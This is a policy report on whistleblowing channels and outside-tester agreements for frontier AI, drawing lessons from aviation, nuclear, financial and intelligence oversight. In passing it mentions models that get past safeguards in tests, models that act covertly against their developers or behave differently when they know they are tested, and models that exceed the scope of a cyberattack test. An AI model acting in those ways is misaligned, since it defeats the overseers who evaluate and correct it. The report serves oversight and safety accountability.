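The review's *Appendices A to K* list suggestions that would help both the evaluator and the tester. These include widening the definition of "worker", possibly to cover relationships outside an organisation, and creating more prescribed persons for particular sectors. Contributors also suggested reversing the burden of proof, according to BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform*.

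A change to the law in April 2026 added sexual harassment to the list of wrongdoing but did not fill the gaps for AI testers. That month the business minister Kate Dearden told Parliament that the government would consult on the whistleblowing framework in the summer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the consultation has opened. Adding a recipient for frontier AI would probably be quicker than protecting testers against developers, because ministers can amend the list of recipients by order, whereas protecting testers would probably require an act of Parliament.

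## Choosing an outside body to receive reports: aviation, nuclear power and finance

British ministers could choose a recipient for reports about frontier AI and add it to their list by order. California chose its attorney general, and the European Union chose its AI Office. One way to judge these choices is to consider how each recipient would need to handle the evaluator's report in the invented case. The report consists of the logs of twenty attempts, six successful, on a model that the company is about to release.

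The recipient needs enough technical skill to read the logs and see that the answer depends on the launch filters. It needs secure storage, because the logs contain prompts that defeat the model's safeguards. It should not depend on the developer for money or access to models. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute have the skill, but a developer could decline to send either of them its next model. The recipient also needs the power at least to demand the results of any filter tests, and ideally to delay the release. It has to respond quickly, because the evaluator has only days and most official deadlines run to months.

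Few bodies have all of these qualities, because people are reluctant to confide in an agency that might punish them, and a company can ignore an agency that has no power to punish. Aviation, nuclear power and finance have each dealt with this problem differently.

### Aviation: why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. OpenAI's warning of May 2026 also came about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack,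 but it did not reach the right leaders even within OpenAI.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon arranged for the space agency NASA to run the system and agreed to pay for it, and NASA began taking reports a year later. Pilots had reason not to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to a passage quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. NASA employed aviation researchers and had no power over pilots.

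The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how NASA handles reports of hazards and mistakes, which anyone may submit. The form includes a strip with the reporter's identity, which NASA's analysts can use to ask the reporter questions. NASA then time-stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Analysts also delete everything else in the report that could identify the people involved. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA and others as soon as it has removed these details. However, NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. According to the FAA, the system had never had a breach of confidentiality under NASA's management as of 2021.

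The receipt is valuable to the reporter. The FAA will not use the report itself as evidence, but it may learn of the same violation from another source. It can then still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
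3. The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
4. The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they should have become aware of it.

NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a filing with the White House budget office, estimates that airlines forward about 85% of the aviation reports from their own internal systems. Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each.

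By April 2026 NASA had issued about 8,150 alerts, or one for every 280 reports. It does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and it cannot make anyone act on an alert. NASA says its data contributed to several important changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts pilots' non-essential activities at critical stages of a flight. It also accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

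### What an AI version would need

An AI reporting system could also separate the people who receive reports from the people who punish. It would probably be most useful for near misses. An engineer who had left a test environment open to the internet might admit it to a neutral body, which could then warn other developers to check theirs. Engineers would need a waiver of penalties only where they faced a penalty from a regulator, which is rare at present.

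The evaluator in the invented case, by contrast, made no mistake and has nothing to fear from a regulator. The danger comes from the employer, and the FAA's waiver restricts only the FAA. (A separate aviation statute covers retaliation by airlines, and Senator Grassley's bill borrows its burden-of-proof rules.) The waiver was also designed for inadvertent lapses, whereas the managers' decision to release the model was deliberate.

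Removing names would also protect AI staff less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, so a report without a name could have come from any of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, and managers who read "six successes in twenty attempts on an unreleased model" would know at once which evaluator or tester had reported it. NASA could hide a pilot's identity by leaving out the airline and the date, but if an AI body left out the model and the attack, other companies would learn little from the report.

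Aviation also has agreed terms for what goes wrong, so "near midair collision" means roughly the same thing to every pilot. AI has no such terms, and the OpenAI team that saw an agent post on an improvised message board might not have recognised it as something to report. California's definition of a critical safety incident would not have helped, because it mostly requires actual harm. A reporting body could begin with a short list of reportable events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, or a tester defeating a safeguard that the developer had relied on to approve a release.

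NASA doesn't need powers of its own because the FAA can change the rules for every airline. The largest gap for an American AI version of NASA's system is that no federal regulator has similar authority over frontier developers, so the system would mostly send its alerts to the companies themselves.

### Nuclear power: one agency receives reports and enforces the rules

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses, inspects and fines American nuclear plants, and also takes reports from their workers. It calls these reports allegations, and defines an allegation as any unproven claim that something is improper or inadequate in the activities it regulates. A worker can therefore report a danger without naming a broken rule.

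The NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations* describes how the agency handles reports. The NRC encourages workers to tell their employer first, but they may go straight to the agency. Any NRC employee who hears an allegation must pass it to a coordinator, who convenes a review board. The board can order an inspection or investigation, refer the matter to another agency, ask the company to look into it, or decide that no action is needed. The NRC normally sends an acknowledgement within 30 days. It aims to finish simple cases within six months, and then tells the worker what it concluded.

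If the danger is urgent, the NRC immediately asks the company to investigate and correct it. This is probably fastest, since the company has the records and the engineers. But in the invented case, this approach would send the concern back to the managers who had already rejected it, so an AI regulator would need to demand the filter results and judge them itself.

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 the year before, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Over five years it confirmed about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of nuclear materials. The unconfirmed reports may still have been useful. An agency that confirmed nearly every report would probably be hearing only from people who had waited until they were certain.

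The NRC also uses the number of reports to find troubled workplaces. It compares each reactor site's count with the median, which was three in 2024, and looks more closely at sites far above it, allowing for the size of the workforce. Two sites stood out that year. At Saint Lucie in Florida, reports from workers had risen from 4 to 20. NRC staff interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns with their superiors. At Quad Cities in Illinois, where reports had risen from 3 to 11, the NRC found that workers felt able to raise concerns.

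This probably differs from the study of American public companies, in which more internal reports went with fewer fines, because these reports go to the regulator. Workers who report inside the company still expect it to listen, and a sudden rise in reports to the regulator may mean that they have stopped expecting that. An AI regulator could watch for the same change, but there are so few frontier developers that a single unhappy team could distort the comparison.

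Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules forbid companies and their contractors to punish workers who raise safety concerns. In 2020 the agency fined the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, $606,942 for reprisals against two former employees (Nuclear News, *TVA fined over employee protection violations*, 2020). The NRC cannot restore a worker's job or lost pay, so a worker seeking either must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. The NRC also normally investigates retaliation only if the worker lets it disclose their name, because it would be hard to ask an employer about a dismissal without identifying the person dismissed.

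Retaliation cases are slow and hard to prove. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not confirmed any of the retaliation claims it received in 2024, although most of those that merited investigation were still open. It had offered mediation in 18 cases, and both sides accepted in eight.

### When the regulator's own experts disagree

The NRC has two other procedures for its own employees and contractors. They can file a differing professional opinion if they disagree with an established agency position, or a "nonconcurrence" if the position is still a draft. Staff use these procedures about ten times a year or less, out of thousands of decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

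This procedure is close to what the evaluator needs, because the dispute with the managers is about technical judgement and nobody has to accuse anyone of misconduct. A frontier developer could adopt it, and so could an AI regulator whose own experts disagreed about a model.

Until recently, the NRC's process for differing professional opinions would have been far too slow for the evaluator in the invented case, who has eight business days. The NRC used to allow 135 business days and did not always meet that target. In March 2026 it cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days. It now ranks each dispute by its importance for safety and relieves the reviewers of other work until they finish. Two trials of the nonconcurrence procedure took an average of 7.5 business days.

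The NRC made this change after Congress and the White House told it to work more efficiently, not mainly to help dissenters. Its executive director for operations, Mike King, said that many of the disputes were "not all that safety significant" and that the reviews would be as thorough as before. Two trials are too few to show whether the reviews are as thorough, but they suggest that much of the old delay came from reviewers having other work.

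### Millstone: a strong regulator that did not listen

In March 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, discovered that the company was running its Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut outside the reactor's safety limits. At each refuelling, workers moved all the hot fuel into a storage pool at once, although the plant's safety analysis assumed they would normally move a third. The pool was receiving nearly three times the heat anyone had analysed, and Galatis feared it could boil if the main cooling system failed.

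Time reported the case in 1996. The shortcut saved the company about two weeks per refuelling, and so about $7 million in replacement power at $500,000 a day. Galatis's supervisors denied for 18 months that there was a problem. They hired outside consultants, who agreed with Galatis. In April 1994 Galatis went to the NRC, waited months, and then filed the complaint again. NRC officials had known about the practice for a decade. Meanwhile, the company downgraded Galatis's performance evaluation and sent the personnel file to its lawyers.

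The NRC eventually investigated both the company and itself. Its review team found that for years Millstone had not tolerated dissent, and that managers already knew about every problem the team identified (NRC, 1996). One of the NRC's own failings was its attitude that allegations were "a necessary burden" that took time from more important work. This attitude was partly excusable, because the great majority of the reports from Millstone had little safety significance. But a few did matter, and the NRC could find those only by taking every report seriously.

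The NRC ordered the company to hire an independent organisation to oversee how it treated employees' concerns and to report findings to the company and the NRC at the same time. All three Millstone reactors had shut down by early 1996. The following year the NRC proposed a fine of $2.1 million, its largest to date (NRC, 1997). The shutdown cost far more than the fine. One reactor never restarted, and the repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the owner (Union of Concerned Scientists, *NRC Safety Culture*, 2017).

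The workers who had suffered retaliation waited even longer. In 1999, after the NRC's inspector general questioned how NRC staff had handled several dismissals, an independent team found that the company had retaliated against three employees in 1993 and 1995. The NRC announced formal violations but did not impose a fine, because the company had since reformed (NRC, 1999).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had expert staff and the power to close the Millstone plant, but that was not enough to make it a reliable recipient of reports. Someone also has to check the body that receives them, as the NRC's inspector general did in this case. Publishing the number of unanswered reports would help too. The NRC now posts monthly figures for open and confirmed allegations.

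Galatis could show that the company had exceeded the maximum heat load in the plant's written safety analysis. An AI evaluator has no such limit to cite, because nobody has agreed what success rate makes a model too dangerous to release. A frontier developer also needs no licence, and no American agency can shut down its models the way the NRC can close a reactor. An AI regulator could begin by requiring each developer to state, before testing, which results would stop a release, so that evaluators have a number to cite.

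### Finance: paying for reports

The SEC receives reports of securities violations and pays for some of them. To qualify, a person must volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is between 10% and 30% of the money the authorities collect, according to the SEC.

Suppose an employee reports that a developer misled investors about its safety tests, and the SEC orders the company to pay $40 million but collects only $30 million. The award would be between $3 million and $9 million. If two employees had helped, they would share that amount. If the SEC had ordered the company to pay only $900,000, there would be no award. In setting the amount within the range, the SEC considers how useful the information was and whether the person used the company's own reporting channel. It can reduce the award if the person delayed unreasonably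 or took part in the fraud.

| Fiscal year | Tips | People who received awards | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 24,980 | 47 | More than $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | 48 | More than $60 million |

The figures for tips come from Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Awards were even higher in 2023, at $600 million, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. The fall in 2025 does not show that the reports got worse, because the number of people who received awards hardly changed and a few huge payments can dominate a year's total. In 2024, for example, two people shared about $98 million.

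Any one tip is unlikely to lead to an award. In 2025 the SEC paid about one person for every 560 tips it received, although this is only a rough guide because awards usually concern tips from earlier years. More tips also mean more work for the SEC's enforcement staff, which Outten & Golden, another whistleblower law firm, describes as lean. The firm also says the agency has disbanded some units.

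### Whether rewards help

Some evidence suggests that financial rewards encourage people to report wrongdoing. In a study of large American corporate frauds from 1996 to 2004, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, but only 14% in industries where such claims were not available. Health care differs from those industries in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

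In 2014 Britain's financial regulators advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers, saying they had seen no evidence that payments produced more reports or better ones. They also worried that people would make malicious reports or bypass their employers. The worry about bypassing employers seems exaggerated, at least for the SEC, since most of its successful whistleblowers had already reported inside the company.

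Another reason the SEC's method is a poor fit for AI is that it pays whistleblowers only when a company is penalized. In the best outcome of the invented case, someone tests the filters, finds that they fail, and postpones the release. Nobody is harmed and the company pays no penalty, so the evaluator would receive no award. An evaluator who wanted one would do better to wait until the company had misled investors or broken the law.

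The awards would also be small. A 10% to 30% share of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $100,000 to $300,000, well below a year's median pay for an engineer at Anthropic. A single maximum penalty would not qualify for an award under the SEC's threshold, which requires more than $1 million.

A fixed payment for a report that leads to a confirmed safety fix would reward prevention. But evaluators are already paid to find dangerous behaviour, and a bounty might tempt them to keep a finding from colleagues until they had reported it outside. The SEC excludes compliance and audit staff from awards, with some exceptions, to avoid a similar conflict. Public money would be better spent covering an evaluator's legal costs and lost income while a case continues, because this would reduce the financial harm of reporting without making it profitable.

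Two parts of the SEC's whistleblower system would suit AI better than its financial awards. People can report anonymously through a lawyer and still claim an award later, and Rule 21F-17 bars companies from using contracts to stop people from reporting. An AI regulator could adopt both protections without offering awards.

### Intelligence: reporting secrets to people cleared to hear them

Like evaluators whose evidence contains hazardous details, intelligence staff must be careful about who sees their evidence, but they face stricter limits because showing it to the wrong person can be a crime. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee or contractor takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, a watchdog within the government whose staff have security clearances. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.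 The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may still approach the committees, but must first give notice and follow instructions for contacting them securely.

A complaint can stall with the head of the agency, who may have an interest in it. In August 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence consulted the Justice Department and did not forward the complaint to the congressional intelligence committees within the required seven days. The committees learned of the complaint from the inspector general and received its text about two weeks later.

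A body that receives reports about AI could use the same idea by splitting each report in two. A short description would state what the model did and how often, in terms that officials without special training could understand. A sealed annex, open only to vetted specialists, would contain the prompts that produced the behavior and the model's answers. California's attorney general could then handle the legal side of the evaluator's report and borrow specialists from elsewhere to review the annex.

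The rest of the model is hard to apply to private developers. They have no inspector general with a legal right to see their records, and the full 21 days would be too slow for most releases. The 2019 case is also a good argument against letting a company forward complaints about itself.

### Where an AI insider can go now

The table compares the main bodies that could receive a report about a frontier model today. Several have no legal duty to do anything with the report.

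| Body | Technical skill | Secure handling | Independence from developers | Power to act | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Mainly legal | Exempt from public records requests | Yes | Can seek penalties for breaches of SB 53; unclear for danger alone | No deadline |
| SEC | Finance and fraud | Accepts anonymous reports | Yes | Can investigate and punish misleading statements to investors | Often years |
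| Member of Congress | Varies | Varies by office | Formally yes | Can publicise a concern; committees can demand evidence | Days, if the member is interested |
| EU AI Office | AI specialists | Anonymous two-way inbox | Yes | Can demand documents, impose fines and have a model restricted or recalled | Receipt in 7 working days, feedback in 3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | High | Government systems | Needs developers' cooperation to test models early | None over a release | No deadline |
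| METR and similar groups | High | Varies | Need developers' cooperation to test models early | None | No deadline |
| Support organisations | Mainly legal | Strongest when a lawyer receives the material | Yes | None | Can advise before any report |

The EU AI Office comes closest to meeting the criteria. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Its timetable is still too slow for the invented case. An evaluator employed in California would be legally safer reporting to the attorney general, whose office would probably understand the report less well.

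Support organisations instead help a person decide whether to report, to whom, and how to avoid a serious mistake. AIWI helps AI insiders put questions to independent experts, so the evaluator could ask whether such a success rate is alarming without revealing which company had the problem. Whistleblower Aid, an American nonprofit, provides lawyers, and Protect, a British charity, gives free legal advice. Psst, another nonprofit, lets technology workers store a description of a concern in an encrypted "safe", where its staff can look for others with the same concern. That could be useful in the invented case, since the evaluator and the tester have made the same finding and their contracts may stop them from discussing it.

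None of these groups can demand a document or delay a release. Their advice is safest when it comes from a lawyer, because the federal trade-secret immunity can cover what an insider tells a lawyer but not what they tell an AI expert at a charity. An insider is therefore safer speaking to the lawyer before uploading any logs. How the lawyer is paid also matters, because a firm that takes its fee from SEC awards has a reason to look for fraud on investors even when the client is mainly worried about safety.

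A government that wanted to fill the gap could create two offices. The first would take reports as NASA does, with technical analysts, secure storage and no power to punish anyone. It would have to pass any credible report of severe danger to the second office within two working days, removing the reporter's name where that would help. The second office would have powers closer to the NRC's, including the power to demand test results and hold a release for a few days while it read them. An inspector general would audit both. The second office is harder to create because it needs a new law, but without it the first could do little more than write to the developer.

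Until then, the evaluator should probably call a lawyer on the first day, while the company is still reviewing the concern through its own channel. The lawyer can compare the managers' decision with the developer's published framework and prepare a report to the attorney general that describes the results but leaves out the prompts. The attorney general may not be able to stop the release but could write to the developer before Thursday and ask whether anyone has tested the filters.

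## What agreements with outside testers say today

The evaluator in the invented case has a few laws to rely on when writing to the attorney general. The contracted tester, who got the same six successes in twenty attempts, has almost none, so what the tester can safely do depends mostly on the testing agreement.

An agreement with an outside tester normally specifies what the tester will examine and with what access, who pays, which people the developer will admit, what they must keep secret, and what the developer may review or remove before they publish. Some recent agreements also cover disputes about these terms. No complete agreement between a frontier developer and a testing group seems to be public, so it is harder to find out whether they cover what happens if a tester reports a danger and the developer does nothing.

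The public has only excerpts of these agreements that a developer selected and summaries that the two sides wrote. Most of this material concerns OpenAI, which makes OpenAI easy to criticise, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's terms are stricter than Google DeepMind's or Anthropic's. A contract may also contain terms that its summary leaves out.

### OpenAI's contract excerpts from 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes passages from its contracts with groups that test models before release. The passages seem to come from at least two kinds of contract, because one calls the tester a "Supplier" and another a "Researcher". There may be no group that agreed to all of them.

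The supplier terms define confidential information broadly, to include anything the tester learns about OpenAI's business, products or research, the tester's own work, the outputs of unreleased models, and the terms of the agreement. The tester may use its work in a non-commercial publication only after OpenAI approves the text in writing. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has cleared reports by METR and Apollo Research this way.

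Under these terms, the tester in the invented case could not tell outsiders about the six successes, and might still be unable to after the release. The contract counts each unreleased "version" and "snapshot" as a non-public model, so results from a test checkpoint stay confidential even if a slightly different version goes on sale. The researcher terms are less strict because they exempt results from a version that the public can use. A researcher could repeat the twenty attempts after the release and publish the results, but by then customers would have the model. Confidentiality under the researcher terms also ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but that is too late to help with a model that is about to ship.

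The researcher terms permit disclosures "required by law or court order", as long as the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This helps a tester who receives a subpoena, but not one who wants to warn a regulator voluntarily. The excerpts contain no exception for voluntary warnings, though the full contracts may. Even if they don't, federal trade-secret immunity would cover a confidential report to an American official about a suspected violation of law, but not a report of danger without a suspected violation.

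OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. These practices remove the crudest conflict of interest, but a group that takes no money still needs OpenAI to invite it back.

Developers also controlled disclosure in a larger exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and described how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which could include non-public information only if the companies had approved it. METR designed the exercise to recur at intervals rather than follow product releases. METR therefore need not report findings under pressure from a launch date, but a company could release a dangerous model between rounds.

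### The promises of September 2026

The Hugging Face incident made the usual testing arrangement look inadequate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about how a company supervises its own use of a model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

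Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and on 12 September Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*, reports that OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. Assessors would also check whether staff had followed the conditions in those arguments. In return, developers would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could request redactions.

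OpenAI also made commitments in an accord with the White House that September, and it presents its November pilots as fulfilling them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds that plausible. However, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he notes that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's stronger promise, and he takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from that promise. The accord's wording on outside evaluators is unconfirmed, so it is unclear how much access it requires or whether it gives evaluators any way to report a danger. It does not seem to require much, since Mowshowitz also writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to run the pilots. Koch and his co-authors object to the White House's general approach of relying on companies to police themselves.

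### What the four groups will examine

OpenAI announced the pilots on 16 November. The four assignments differ a good deal:

- Apollo will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developer's intentions. It will test OpenAI's claims that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.
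- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two have also agreed provisionally on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, judging how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It hopes for a more complete assessment in early 2027.
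- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training and help OpenAI find and fix problems.

Goodfire's assignment is the least like an independent check, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares the assignment to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

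Transluce gives the fullest account of its terms. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce may read safety-case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and may use some of its own tools on the models.

### What the assessors may publish

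Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI can read it first and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. This looks better for the tester than the 2025 supplier terms, which required OpenAI's written approval, but it is unclear what happens if Transluce refuses a request and OpenAI insists.

Apollo's terms also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to the statement Mowshowitz quotes. This limit is useful but perhaps weak, because most unfavourable findings from inside a company will rest on confidential evidence, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality instead.

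A stricter rule applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may examine at least one but may not publish results about it, so the public report will cover only released models. OpenAI has an understandable interest in hiding what its next model can do, but an assessor who saw something like the warning of May 2026 in an internal model could not tell the public about it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. Unless OpenAI agrees to wider disclosure, the committee is the only body outside management that is sure to see them.

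Apollo may also hear things from OpenAI's staff that it cannot publish. If an unapproved employee approaches its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person. Even after an approved conversation, Apollo can publish what it heard only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that nobody has tested a model's launch filters. OpenAI could decline to attest to that, and the assessor might have no other way to prove it. A rule against publishing unverified remarks is sensible, since employees can be mistaken, but in a case like this the company under assessment decides whether the remark can be published.

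If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers OpenAI's agreement to it essential to the pilot. Transluce has a similar right. This improves on the 2025 supplier terms, which made the agreement itself confidential, as OpenAI's old exit papers did for departing employees.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

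Within three weeks, Apollo used its freedom to complain. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, think Apollo may now be unable to reach a definite conclusion. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the complaint a mischaracterisation.

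The clause defining the scope is not public, so outsiders cannot settle this. OpenAI's description of the first stage seems to favour Apollo, because it offers "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", in the plural. But the word "selected" leaves OpenAI wide discretion over which ones. The disagreement matters because three of the four claims that Apollo will test are negative. One example would disprove the claim that models never attempted subversion, but an assessor needs to search widely before supporting it.

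Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees and are not there "to do a specific job".

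OpenAI replies that embedded assessments are too new to have standards. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says these assessors are getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also points out that assessors can request official statements about things they learn informally.

The critics are right that this is less than Altman promised, and Transluce's own description of its access supports them. Korbak's objection to specific jobs is less convincing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising assessments around particular safety claims, which gives the assessor a definite question to answer. A narrow question becomes a problem when the developer also narrows the evidence. An assessor with broad access can still notice that a safety case left something out, but probably not if they see only the files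 chosen for the job. OpenAI's defence that this is a first attempt is reasonable for a six-week pilot, but it will be harder to accept if the larger assessment planned for 2027 has the same limits.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic seems to have gone further. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews in October 2026. METR had already worked inside the company in March.

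In early November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. NPR reports that the findings worried people in the field because they raised the question of how close the leading companies are to having AI build its successors. METR can evidently publish alarming findings, which is better evidence of independence than a promise. But this is only one report, and outsiders cannot tell what Anthropic asked METR to leave out.

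METR's terms at Anthropic for handling redactions, disputes and unresolved dangers are unconfirmed. "Employee-level" access describes what METR can see, but it doesn't establish whom a METR researcher should call if Anthropic's managers reject a warning. An employee with full access can have the same problem, as the evaluator in the invented case does.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluations, publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent testers. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot, which may not meet the standard. This documentation should make the conditions easier to compare with those of other assessments.

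Requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they discover. Transluce wrote its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to satisfy this requirement. When it finds a serious security flaw in a publicly available system, Transluce generally tells the developer first and then the public within 60 days, unless the two agree to wait longer because the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the flaw. The policy counts universal jailbreaks as security flaws, but not deception or most other bad behaviour, which Transluce decides whether to disclose case by case. Transluce may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw, and may withhold details that would mainly help attackers.

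The 60-day limit gives the developer a reason to act, because the tester will stay silent only that long. But it covers only systems that the public can already use. If the tester in the invented case followed this policy and told the developer ten days before the release, the 60 days would end 50 days after customers got the model. Transluce also says that a non-disclosure agreement may stop it from following the policy, and promises to keep to the policy's spirit where it can. Testers who sign such agreements are often the ones who see a model before its release, so the limit is weakest when an early warning would help most.

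### Whether the agreements lack an escalation procedure

An escalation procedure is a written rule for who is told next about an unresolved finding, and after how long. Ganz and Koch argued that if a developer ignores outside evaluators, a non-disclosure agreement can stop the evaluators from going to the developer's board or a regulator. This is now partly out of date for OpenAI's agreements.

Transluce has a procedure for disputes with OpenAI about the work itself. Disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions go to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that is not enough, Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The protocols in OpenAI's announcement cover dispute resolution for embedded assessments generally, so the other three groups presumably have some route too.

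A tester that had all the access it wanted and faced no redactions may still believe that the developer is about to release something dangerous. An agreement that covered this case would name someone to receive the finding, set a deadline for an answer, and let the tester go to an outside body if no answer came or the answer was plainly inadequate.

Transluce's terms arguably give it someone to warn, a committee responsible for safety. The right to raise "concerns" with the committee appears in a passage about disagreements over conditions, but the committee would be foolish to reject a warning for that reason. The committee will also get the unredacted report, though only after the assessment is over. Transluce mentions no deadline for the committee to respond and no regulator or other outside authority that Transluce may approach. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure periods, which give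 the developer time to fix a flaw before publication but don't set a deadline for deciding what to do about it.

A company's whistleblowing policy might give a tester someone else to report to, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both seem to cover outside testers. But neither policy sets a deadline for deciding on a safety report, and contracted testers may not know that the policy applies to them.

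OpenAI has promised clearer escalation when models exceed the permitted scope of an outside test. Britain's AI Security Institute told the company on 3 August 2026 that models from OpenAI and another developer had done so in a cyberattack test that began on 25 July. In its account of such incidents, OpenAI refers to establishing "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes". These would help a developer learn quickly that an outside test has gone wrong, but would not necessarily help a tester whose warning the developer has already dismissed.

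In the table, "unconfirmed" means that the agreement may or may not contain the term.

| Agreement or policy | Route for disputes about access or redaction | Recipient for an unresolved danger | Deadline for the developer's answer | Right to take the danger outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | None in the excerpts | None in the excerpts | None in the excerpts | Only disclosures that a law or court requires |
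| Transluce at OpenAI | Contact, executives, then board committee; direct access to the committee if needed | Arguably the board committee | None stated | No outside authority named; no publication about internal-only models |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Yes, under OpenAI's general protocols; details unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | May publish after redaction and describe the limits; reports to authorities unconfirmed |
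| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | Yes, under OpenAI's general protocols; details unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Some publication; reports to authorities unconfirmed |
| METR at Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Has published findings; reports to authorities unconfirmed |
| Transluce's disclosure policy, under AEF-1 | Not covered | The affected developer | None, but the tester's silence generally ends after 60 days for security flaws in public systems | Yes, to the public, unless a binding agreement prevents it |

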